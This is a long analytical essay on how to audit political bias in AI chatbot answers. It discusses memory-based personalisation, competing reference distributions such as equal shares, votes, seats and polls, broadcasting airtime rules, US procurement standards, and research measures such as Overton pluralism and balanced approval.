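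API results still matter for voters who use other companies' products built on these models, and they can reveal a preference that the ChatGPT app's safeguards normally hide. But an audit of what ChatGPT's users read has to collect answers from the app itself.

### Answers that change during a campaign

Damião and colleagues collected most of their answers within a few days of each election, and the shares might have been different a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that, in a larger project, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million responses.

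Some of the questions asked which candidate a trait described. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that over the campaign, "charismatic" and "compassionate" moved mostly towards Kamala Harris, while "competent" and "trustworthy" moved towards Donald Trump. The researchers caution that Harris's nomination was not necessarily the only cause. Many models also answered "other" or "unsure" more than 40% of the time, so a candidate's share could change just because a model became more willing to answer.

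Web search can also change a model's answers. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, read and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. They point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so current facts about a race have to come from the web. Grok relied heavily on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia.

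If auditors record these pages, they can divide a party's gap into two parts:

gap from polls = (answer share − share in the pages) + (share in the pages − poll share)

Suppose a party has 20% in the polls, 30% of the coverage in the pages a chatbot reads and 32% of its answer. Of the 12-point gap between the polls and the answer, ten points come from the pages and two from how the model used them. Better summarising could remove only those two points, and the other ten would need a different remedy. The model also chose what to search for, so it may be partly responsible for the ten points too.

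### Different answers for different users

All these measures use one set of output shares per question for each chatbot, but the shares can differ between users when answers are personalised. ChatGPT can draw on previous conversations, so a user who has often complained about taxes and one who has often asked about abortion rights may get different answers about the same Senate race.

The Princeton researchers tested this from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterms, with 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used the participants' own accounts to send questions about the candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

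Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without knowing which ones had used memory. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes:

memory effect = average difference between settings − average difference within a setting

Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. For example, if two answers without memory typically differed by 0.5 points, answers with and without it would differ by about 0.6. With memory, answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The change seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

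The effects are small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. The comparison may miss some personalisation, because the model can often still access a user's name and approximate location when memory is off. It also measures slant, so it can't show how many points of coverage either party gained.

A shift towards the user's side can make an answer more or less balanced. In one published example, a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for, and the rating moved from −1.5 (favouring Democrats) without memory to 0 (balanced) with it. For a Democrat in Michigan, it moved from 0 to −3, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Both shifts were far larger than average.

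When a chatbot personalises its answers, an audit could report the party shares in a new account with no history, the shares each user gets, or the average over all users. Suppose a chatbot gives each user's own side 60% of the coverage and the other side 40%. If the users divide evenly, the average is 50/50 and its distance from equal shares is zero, although each user's answer is 0.10 from equal shares. If 70% of the users are on the left, the average becomes 54/46, even though the chatbot treats both sides the same way.

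Asking again doesn't help these users, because a personalised imbalance, unlike one that comes from chance, favours the same side each time. Auditors who use only new accounts or the API also can't detect it, however many answers they collect.

Audits therefore need many users more than many answers per user. If B is the standard deviation of a party's share between users, W is the standard deviation between one user's answers, U is the number of users and n is the number of answers from each:

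standard error of the average = √(B²/U + W²/(U × n))

Suppose B is 5 points and W is 10. Asking one account 100 times gives a standard error of 5.1 points for the average over all users, while asking 100 accounts once each reduces it to 1.1. Few audits do this, probably because recruiting people is much harder than sending questions to an API. A separate MIT group is also studying how answers about the midterms vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the group's researchers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

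Sometimes an answer should depend on the user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Equal coverage of all three candidates would not have answered her question. Such advice, like that of the Dutch voting aids, should be judged by whether it fits what the voter wants. But if she had only asked where the candidates stood on housing, her politics would not have justified giving any of them less space.

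## Choosing a fair reference distribution

Every representation gap depends on the choice of reference distribution. Equal shares, vote shares, seat shares and poll shares are all defensible choices, and an answer that matches one of them will show a gap against any that differs from it.

### Why no output can match two references

Suppose a group has share p in a model's output, r in one reference distribution and s in another. The gap between r and s can't be larger than the gap from r to p plus the gap from p to s:

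|r − s| ≤ |r − p| + |p − s|

Adding up this inequality over all groups and halving both sides turns each term into a total variation distance. The output's distances from the two references therefore add up to at least the distance between the references, which is the triangle inequality. If the references differ, the output can't be at distance zero from both.

For the twenty invented posts, equal shares (33/33/33) and source shares (50/20/30) are 0.17 apart. A summary's distances from these two references must add up to at least 0.17, so at least one of them is 0.08 or more. The sum is at this minimum whenever each group's share lies between its two reference shares. Summary C (5/2/3) reaches the minimum, with a distance of 0 from source shares and 0.17 from equal shares. B (4/3/3) also reaches it, with distances of 0.10 and 0.07. Choosing between B and C is therefore a question of values.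 The distances for A (7/1/2) add up to 0.57, far above the minimum.

The same inequality holds for Wasserstein distance, the largest gap and the Gallagher index. Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't satisfy it, but is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it also can't give an output a score of zero against two different references.

Electoral mathematics has a close parallel in the choice between two standards for a fair map of electoral districts with two parties, which *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (Ellenberg, 2020) compares. Proportional representation requires a party's share of seats to equal its share of votes. The efficiency gap counts wasted votes, which are all votes for losing candidates and any votes for a winner beyond half, and requires both parties to waste equally many. This happens when each party's seat share is twice its vote share, minus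 one half. A party with 60% of the votes should get 60% of the seats by the first standard and 70% by the second. The two standards agree only when the votes are evenly split.

Software that makes decisions about people raises the same problem. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) cites a proof that several plausible measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once except in rare cases. He concludes that people have to choose between them before the technical work can start.

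### Equal shares and how the groups are drawn

Equal shares give every group the same chance to persuade. A reader who wants to compare positions needs a full statement of each one, however few people hold it. Equal shares also require no data about each group's support, and they don't give an advantage to parties that did well in the previous election.

Binns describes a theory that supports this view in some settings. According to the theory, society has separate "spheres of justice" with different rules of fairness. An employer may choose the most qualified applicant, for example, but the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent. If the chance to be heard before an election belongs in the same sphere as the vote, it should be equal too.

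Treating political positions equally is a different aim from treating people equally, because some parties have more supporters than others. If one party has 40% support and another has 2%, equal coverage gives the smaller party twenty times as much space per supporter.

Equal shares also depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Suppose a country has three left-wing parties and one right-wing party. Equality by party gives the left 75% of the coverage, and equality by side gives it 50%, so every answer misses at least one of these targets by 12.5 points or more. Someone deciding which of the four parties to vote for has a reason to want equality by party, while someone deciding whether taxes should rise probably wants equality by side.

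Under equality by party, a party could split in two and get two shares of coverage instead of one. When the Dutch parties GroenLinks and PvdA formed a joint list, their combined entitlement would have fallen from two shares to one, even with no change in their support. Vote shares avoid this problem because a merged party's share is the sum of the original parties' shares, as long as their voters stay.

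If every group gets an equal share, adding a centre to the left and right lowers each side's share from 50% to 33%. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderate views are themselves a political position, so a researcher can't leave the centre out on the grounds that it is the absence of bias.

An auditor can limit the effect of tiny parties by including only those above some threshold, such as 5% of the vote, and giving each of them an equal share. This may be sensible, but the reference then depends partly on votes, and a party that falls from 5.1% to 4.9% loses its whole share.

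### The shares in the source material

A summary that departs from the balance of its sources can mislead readers about what those sources contain. If fourteen of twenty residents oppose a new road, the council's officials should learn that from the summary. A model that follows the balance of its sources also doesn't need to judge which political views deserve more space.

Copying a source's proportions is only as fair as the process that produced them, so it is much harder to defend when something has distorted the source. An organised campaign may have written half of the comments, or a platform may have banned many of one side's users. Binns quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that statistical facts often result from how people choose to act, so nobody can simply take them for granted when justifying a policy. Lippert-Rasmussen was writing about racial profiling,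 but the argument also applies to a lopsided set of posts.

The reference distribution also depends on who chose the sources. When a user pastes twenty posts into a chatbot, the summary can be compared with each group's share of those posts. If the chatbot finds the posts itself, it could pass that test by choosing one-sided posts and summarising them faithfully, so its selection also needs to be compared with an outside reference.

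### Votes and seats

Votes have an authority that other outside references lack, because officials count them, each voter is counted once, and an auditor can't change the result by rewording a question. But seats are a better measure of power. A reader who asks what a parliament will do about pensions needs to hear most about the parties that can pass a law.

Seat shares can differ greatly from vote shares, though, and the difference may depend mostly on how the districts are drawn. Ellenberg imagines a state with 60 Purple voters and 40 Orange voters, divided into five districts of twenty people. The table shows four ways to draw the districts. The last column gives Purple's representation gap, in percentage points, when a chatbot answer splits its coverage 60/40 and the reference is each party's share of seats.

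| Purple voters in each district | Purple's seats | Purple's seat share | Purple's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 7, 8 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 17, 16 | 2 | 40% | +20 |
| 14, 14, 13, 11, 8 | 4 | 80% | −20 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 | 100% | −40 |

No voter has changed sides, but the same answer appears to favour Purple, favour Orange or be perfectly fair, depending on which map determines the seats. Under the last map Orange wins no seats, so a chatbot that covered parties in proportion to their seats would never mention it.

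Real elections show the same effect. In Canada in 2019, the New Democratic Party won 16% of the vote and the Bloc Québécois 8%, but the Bloc, whose voters all live in one province, won substantially more seats. In Wyoming, about two thirds of voters chose the Republican candidate for governor in 2018, while Republicans held 27 of the 30 seats in the state senate. Ellenberg doesn't think the Wyoming result is necessarily unfair, since a party that leads in almost every district will win almost every seat. Even so, seat share would be a poor basis for dividing up an answer about Wyoming's politics, because it would give Democrats 10% of the answer instead of about a third.

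The choice between vote shares and seat shares as the reference matters more in some countries than in others. Gallagher's figures for 1979 to 1989 imply that the two were close enough in West Germany for an auditor to use either, but that an auditor in Britain would have had to choose between them.

Votes and seats favour established parties because they record the last election. Suppose a new party has reached 15% in the polls but didn't stand last time. Measured against past votes or seats, a chatbot that never mentions the party has a gap of zero, while one that gives it 15% of an answer appears to over-represent it by 15 points. If coverage helps a party win support, a chatbot that follows past results could slow the shift in support that the next election is meant to measure. Defenders of using past results can reply that polls fluctuate and that a party should earn its place through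 real votes. That is reasonable for a party with a brief surge in the polls, but much less reasonable for a party that has led the polls for two years.

Votes can also differ from what people want. Some voters choose their second preference to keep out a candidate they fear, and vote totals leave out people who don't vote.

### Polls, surveys and the question of whose opinion counts

Polls can give a new party a reference share and track changes in support from week to week during a campaign. However, their margin of error is larger relative to a small party's share. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error for a party at 5% is about 1.4 points, so its reference share could be wrong by more than a quarter of its value. Polls can also miss late changes in support, as the success of D66 among last-minute Dutch voters showed.

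Issue surveys are more useful when the groups are sides of a question rather than parties. They include people who don't vote, and they can show disagreement within a party. But their results depend on the wording, and some respondents form an opinion only because an interviewer asked for one. The share of people on each side also doesn't show how much the issue matters to them. If a tenth of a country lives in flood zones and wants better flood defences, matching national opinion could give their case one sentence in ten, even in an answer about flooding.

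Using surveys also requires choosing a population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot used around the world. Fisher and colleagues observe that cultures may disagree about what is biased or neutral, and suggest describing a model's political biases separately for different countries and languages.

The right population also depends on the region within a country and on the question. The Bloc Québécois runs only in Quebec, where it won about 32% of the vote in 2019. Its reference share is therefore about 32% for a voter in Montreal, 8% for Canada as a whole and zero for a voter in Vancouver who asks whom to vote for. If the Vancouver voter asks which parties might hold the balance of power in parliament, the answer should include the Bloc.

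### News coverage and circularity

News coverage reflects what parties are doing. If the governing party has just announced a budget, an answer about the week's politics should give that party a larger share of mentions than its share of the vote. Auditors can also use news coverage as a useful benchmark for testing whether a chatbot adds to the imbalance in the news or only reproduces it.

News coverage is a circular standard of fairness. Journalists can over-report a party because it is provocative, and a chatbot that matches their coverage will then look balanced. The problem gets worse if journalists rely on chatbots for research. Suppose a party has 20% of news coverage, chatbots give it two points more than the news does, and the next year's news adopts the chatbots' share. After five years the party has 30% of the coverage, although an audit each year would have found a gap of only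 two points.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar loop in news recommenders, which choose the articles each reader sees and learn from reading habits that their earlier suggestions helped form. An auditor can at least detect the drift by keeping a fixed baseline from an earlier year, or by reporting the news coverage's own distance from votes.

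### Disputes of fact

All these references fail when the groups disagree about something that evidence can settle. Suppose 30% of a population believes a false claim about a vaccine. A model that matched public opinion would give the false claim three sentences in ten, and one that gave both sides equal space would give it five. The National Education Policy Center published a critique of OpenAI's bias test arguing that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism", where equal treatment leads readers to think that a less credible view is as well supported as its rival.

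One remedy is to weight each view by the evidence for it:

weighted share = (support × evidence weight) / (sum of support × evidence weight over all views)

Suppose three views have 50%, 20% and 30% support, and the first two have a weight of 1. Giving the third a weight of 0.1 reduces its share from 30% to 4%, while a weight of 0.5 reduces it only to 18%. The person who sets the weight therefore decides most of the result, even though the formula looks objective.

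Critics of evidence weighting worry about who will decide what counts as an error. A company or a government could call an opinion an error and reduce its coverage, and experts have sometimes been wrong. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so equal coverage could require a model to include worse information. But if one party makes more false claims than another, evidence weighting will give that party less space, and its supporters will see the kind of gap that an audit is supposed to find.

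An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a matter of evidence, but people who agree about the science can still disagree about whether to tax petrol, so the ordinary reference distributions apply to the tax question. A chatbot can also usefully report in one sentence that 30% of people believe a false claim, then explain why it is false. An audit of such answers should count a party's claims separately from corrections of them, because otherwise the corrections will inflate the party's measured coverage.

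### What theories of democracy imply

Behind these disagreements are different ideas of what political information is for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues set out four theories of democracy and connect them with measures for news recommenders:

- **Liberal.** Readers know best what they need, so a recommender should follow their interests. The reference is each user's own reading history.
- **Participatory.** Citizens should take an active part in public life, so the news should reflect the main opinions in society, with more space for the more common ones.
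- **Deliberative.** Citizens should weigh competing arguments before they decide, so every opinion should get equal space.
- **Critical.** Public debate favours the powerful, so the news should give extra space to voices that people seldom hear.

Their Representation measure, which applies to the last three, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference to the articles a user sees. In the participatory version, an opinion's reference share is its share of all the articles the recommender could have chosen. In the deliberative version, every opinion has the same reference share. The critical version inverts the participatory shares, so the rarest opinion has the largest reference share. In all three versions, a score of zero means a perfect match.

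The table applies the measure to the three summaries of the twenty posts. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't give a formula for the inversion, so the last row uses one divided by each share, scaled so that the results add up to one.

| Theory | Reference (left/centre/right) | Summary A (7/1/2) | Summary B (4/3/3) | Summary C (5/2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 50/20/30 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
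| Deliberative | 33/33/33 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 19/48/32 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The critical row gives the centre nearly half of the text only because few centrists posted, which shows the danger of treating "rare" as "marginalised". A small party of wealthy landowners would benefit in the same way. Vrijenhoek and colleagues partly address this with another measure, Alternative Voices, which compares how often a recommender selects mentions of people from minority groups with how often it selects mentions of everyone else. Someone must still decide who belongs to a minority, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method does so reliably.

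Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that a score of zero on the participatory version means the recommendations represent the opinions in society, but they take the reference distribution from the available articles. If a newspaper's archive leans left, a recommender that leans left to the same degree will score zero. The score is also an average over individual users, although the researchers say that a single set of recommendations needn't cover every opinion as long as all the sets together do. A system that showed each user one side and balanced the sides across users would meet that aim but score badly.

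Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, use a later version of these measures that, unlike the original, accounts for an article's position in the list. They apply it to the angle an article takes on its story, such as economics or crime, so the same choice of reference arises even when the groups aren't political.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not consider any theory inherently better than the others, and they leave the choice to each media company. A newspaper can make that choice openly, and readers who dislike it can buy a different paper. This argument is harder to apply to a chatbot that serves readers of every newspaper.

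Defenders of proportionality can appeal to the participatory theory. If every citizen counts equally, a view with ten times as many supporters has a stronger claim to be heard. Readers who see two views covered at equal length may think the country is evenly divided when it isn't. Proportional shares also give tiny factions no reason to split into more groups to gain coverage.

Critics answer that popularity is a poor guide to what a reader needs to learn. People already know the majority's arguments, and a good new idea may be held by only 3% of the population. A group that is always in the minority would get little space on every question and so have little chance to persuade anyone. Both arguments are sound, but the case for using popularity is more convincing when a reader wants to know what the public believes, and the critics' case is more convincing when a reader is forming an opinion.

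### How broadcasters divide airtime

Broadcasting regulators have had to turn such principles into rules that editors can follow. Britain, Germany and France all mix several references.

The British regulator, Ofcom, requires broadcasters to give parties and independent candidates "due weight" during an election period. Under its Broadcasting Code, broadcasters must consider evidence of past or current support, and must also consider covering candidates with significant views. Ofcom treats election results as better evidence than polls. The code sets no percentages, so editors can respond quickly when a new party rises. But two editors could choose quite different shares and both comply, and the code gives an auditor no reference shares for computing a representation gap.

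Under Germany's Political Parties Act, public bodies that provide services to parties should treat them equally, but may vary the amount according to each party's importance, which depends especially on earlier election results. Lawyers call this graduated equality of opportunity, and public broadcasters follow it when they allocate slots for campaign advertisements. The act also requires that a party with a full parliamentary group in the Bundestag get at least half as much as any other party.

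Suppose three such parties won 50%, 40% and 10% of the vote. Allocating time by votes would give the smallest party a fifth of what the largest gets. Raising that to half changes the ratio to 50:40:25, or 43%, 35% and 22% of the time. The total variation distance from this split is 0.12 to both the vote shares and equal shares, so in this case the floor gives a result almost exactly halfway between the two.

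In France, the reference distribution depends on whether an election campaign is under way. Outside campaigns, the regulator Arcom reserves a third of political speaking time for the president and the government. Broadcasters divide the rest among the parties according to election results, numbers of elected officials, polls and each party's contribution to public debate. They follow a similar principle in the early period before a presidential election, but during the official campaign every candidate gets equal speaking time. In 2022 there were twelve candidates, so each was entitled to 8.3%. In the first round, Emmanuel Macron won 28% of the vote and Nathalie Arthaud 0.6%.

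The French rule is based on the idea that news coverage between elections should reflect who has power and support, while candidates in an upcoming election should compete on equal terms. A chatbot could follow the same calendar, but auditors would then need the date of every answer.

These broadcasting rules don't transfer directly to chatbots. Broadcasters balance their coverage over days or weeks for a shared audience, whereas a chatbot user may read a single answer that nobody else sees. Airtime is also limited, while a chatbot can add another paragraph on request. This makes the case for rationing space weaker, but there is still some reason to do it because few users will ask about parties that the first answer left out.

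### If neutrality can only be approximated

Fisher and colleagues argue that no choice of reference could make a model truly neutral. The idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance. Staying silent doesn't help, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. They add that models learn from biased human data, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

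They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Level | Approximations |
|---|---|
| A single answer | Refuse; give related information without answering; present all reasonable views; label the answer's bias |
| One system | Respond in the same way to every user and to similar topics; mirror each user's views; publish the system's biases |
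| All systems together | Encourage a variety of models with different biases |

None of the eight specifies what share each group should get. Presenting all reasonable views is close to Overton pluralism. Mirroring the user implies the liberal theory's reference distribution. Variety between models applies the test to the whole market instead of to each model. By that standard, the candidates that GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 chose before the 2026 midterms looked fairly balanced when taken together, because the two models' opposite preferences nearly cancelled out.

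Fisher and colleagues also tested the behaviour of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all since superseded. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions about political opinions, while R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and it agreed with human labels in only 75% of a small sample. The label for presenting several views doesn't record how much space each view got, so the 99.3% is weak evidence of proportional coverage.

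The paper acknowledges, as a reply to its main claim, that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. A company can follow a rule that no party's coverage may depend on whether the developer likes that party's policies, even though the rule itself reflects values. The impossibility argument refutes the claim that one reference is neutral from every point of view. It doesn't show that all references are equally good, or that a model can't get closer to a particular one, although someone must choose the reference before "closer" has a meaning.

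### The US government's standard

The US government has demanded neutrality from language models without choosing a reference distribution. *Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order doesn't mention votes, polls, equal shares or any other distribution. Its examples of bias mostly concern race and gender, such as images that changed the race of historical figures.

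The order leaves developers free to choose a reference distribution. It forbids them from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. It also lets vendors comply by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. A company that published its reference distribution would probably satisfy this part of the order, whichever distribution it chose.

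The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo, too, names no reference distribution. In a letter on its own contracts, the Department of Energy (2026) restated the aim in equally general terms, as keeping government systems neutral and nonpartisan.

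The wording has since changed. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations objected that a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, relied on undefined standards (EPIC, 2026). They warned that the government could use its own benchmarks to put political pressure on developers.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's final AI contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at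 any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and formal rulemaking will follow.

A contractor can't tell from these terms whether an answer about Congress should give Republicans half of the space, their share of votes or their share of seats. The critics are right that such vagueness gives officials a lot of discretion. But there is a serious argument against the government naming a reference, because it would then be telling companies how much to say about each party, including the party in power. The order calls for guidance that avoids over-prescription, and Fisher and colleagues note that rules on how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment. Requiring vendors to publish their own reference would reduce officials' discretion without having the government set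 the shares.

### Company evaluations

Developers' own tests also do not specify what share of coverage each political group should get. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question written from different political perspectives. The "reference responses" that OpenAI wrote to guide the scoring are sample answers that illustrate objectivity, not a distribution of shares.

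AI News' *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* defines asymmetric coverage, one of the test's five kinds of bias, as focusing "disproportionately" on one side when "multiple legitimate perspectives exist". This definition implies a correct proportion but doesn't give one, so the language model that grades the answers has to supply it, guided by the scoring rules and sample answers. The reported 30% reduction therefore can't be converted into a representation gap for any party.

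Restricting coverage to "legitimate" perspectives addresses the objection about flat-earth theory, since a grader can decide that only one perspective qualifies. OpenAI's rules for its models contain a similar filter. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version that called for fair representation of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". "Significant" suggests a minimum level of support, and "reliable" suggests a minimum standard of evidence. These criteria determine which views belong in an answer, but not how much space each one gets.

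Tests that use pairs of prompts come closest to implying a reference distribution. The tester asks a model to argue for a policy, then asks it in otherwise identical words to argue against it, and compares the length and quality of the two answers. Anthropic published such a test of its Claude models in November 2025. The implied standard is equal treatment of the two sides of each pair. This works well for a yes-or-no question, but the boundary problem arises again when there are more groups. With three left-wing parties and one right-wing party, the standard would be equal treatment of all four if the test paired every party with every other, but an even split between left and right if it paired the two sides.

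Some researchers, including a team at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, avoid target shares by asking users how slanted an answer seems. Developers who use a target could state it in one line beside their results, for example "equal space for every party with at least 5% in the polls". Critics could then dispute the target, and anyone could check whether the model meets it.

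## Measures that do not fix each group's share in advance

Researchers can also test an answer without deciding what share each group should get. They can check whether the people who hold each view feel represented, whether opposing sides approve equally, whether every large enough bloc is included, or whether a model's texts come close to those that people write. Each approach still requires researchers to decide whose views count and for how much, but that decision is harder to see than a list of shares.

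### Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned Overton pluralism into a score between 0 and 1. They recruited 1,209 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, on subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and the other 45 were mostly about personal values, such as parenting and religion. For each question, participants had three tasks:

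1. Write a short answer giving their own view.
2. Rate how well the answers of eight language models represented that view, from 1 to 5.
3. Vote on at least ten other participants' answers (agree, disagree or neutral).

A program then grouped people who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. Each group counted as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's members rate the answer at least 4 on average.

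coverage of a question = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, including the demand for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported. Its coverage was 0.33, or 0.66 when weighted. The other seven models covered none.

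The models scored from about 0.35 to 0.41 over all 60 questions. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it raised the score to only 0.69. Scores were lower on the political questions, from 0.22 for DeepSeek V3, which had the best score overall, to 0.36 for o4-mini. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

The unweighted score gives tiny groups a lot of influence. Each question had only about 60 participants, and the political questions averaged 9.6 viewpoints. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of nine viewpoints. The four that Llama 4 covered accounted for 43% of the participants, while the four that DeepSeek R1 covered accounted for under 7%, or about four people. If a group has only one member, changing that person's rating from 3 to 4 raises coverage on this question by 11 percentage points.

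The unweighted version of the score treats all viewpoints alike, as an equal reference does, while the weighted version uses the population's shares, as a survey would. Neither version measures how much space an answer gives each viewpoint, so a count of sentences would reveal uneven emphasis that the score misses. But the score is more likely than a count to reveal a misstatement of a party's reasons, because the party's supporters would probably rate the answer poorly.

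The formula also has no penalty for length. Covering another viewpoint can only raise the score, so a model could score well by listing every position it can find. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object that longer answers are harder to read and that adding one group's view may reduce another group's approval. The ratings may limit this problem in practice, since people may not feel well represented by one line in a long list.

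To score new models without another survey, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings. Its average error was 0.66 points, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's ratings of the other seven answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but each run behind this figure replaced only one model's human ratings and kept the other seven. On the political questions, the correlation between all eight predicted scores and all eight human ones is only 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human scores but first in the predicted ones. The predicted scores for later models (0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore rough estimates.

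Covering more views may not make a model seem more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' scores on the political questions with the Stanford ratings of how slanted the models' answers seemed. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted towards Democrats, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

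### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray and colleagues judge an answer by how much each side of an issue approves of it. Equal approval alone isn't enough, because a refusal that annoys everyone equally would pass. They therefore consider only answers on the approval frontier, meaning that no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores:

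maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose two sides give three answers approval scores of 40/40, 70/66 and 80/45. The 40/40 answer has equal scores, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the 70/66 answer. The other two answers are on the frontier, and 70/66 wins because its gap is 4 points rather than 35.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values. They defined the sides of each issue with one survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal. They then adapted ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly loaded. Five models answered the questions normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

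The 7,434 participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), and the number of issues on which each kind of answer had maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
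| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

Every default answer except Grok's was clearly more popular with liberals on average. Conservatives' distrust of AI is unlikely to explain this, because they approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did. Grok's average approval was nearly equal among liberals and conservatives, but its answers were not on the frontier for 19 of the 20 issues, because another answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

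Each side's approval was six points lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued only for its own view, a drop that Stray and colleagues consider small enough for partisans to accept. But even answers that argued only for the other side scored about 0.48, close to the neutral midpoint. Approval therefore differed by only about 27 points between hearing only one's own side and hearing only the other, and the six-point drop is more than a fifth of that difference. The drop was also much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

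### What approval can and can't show

Approval depends partly on the quality of the arguments, which a count of sentences does not measure. If an answer gives each side five sentences but chooses weak arguments for one of them, that side will probably approve less, even though the shares are equal. Stray and colleagues expect each side to disapprove of weak versions of its own case and misleading versions of the other's, which would push models towards strong, honest arguments for both.

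The participants agreed that an answer was "fair" about as often when it argued only for their own side as when it was balanced. Their ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion were also strongly correlated. People may therefore be rating how much they like an answer and not noticing what it leaves out.

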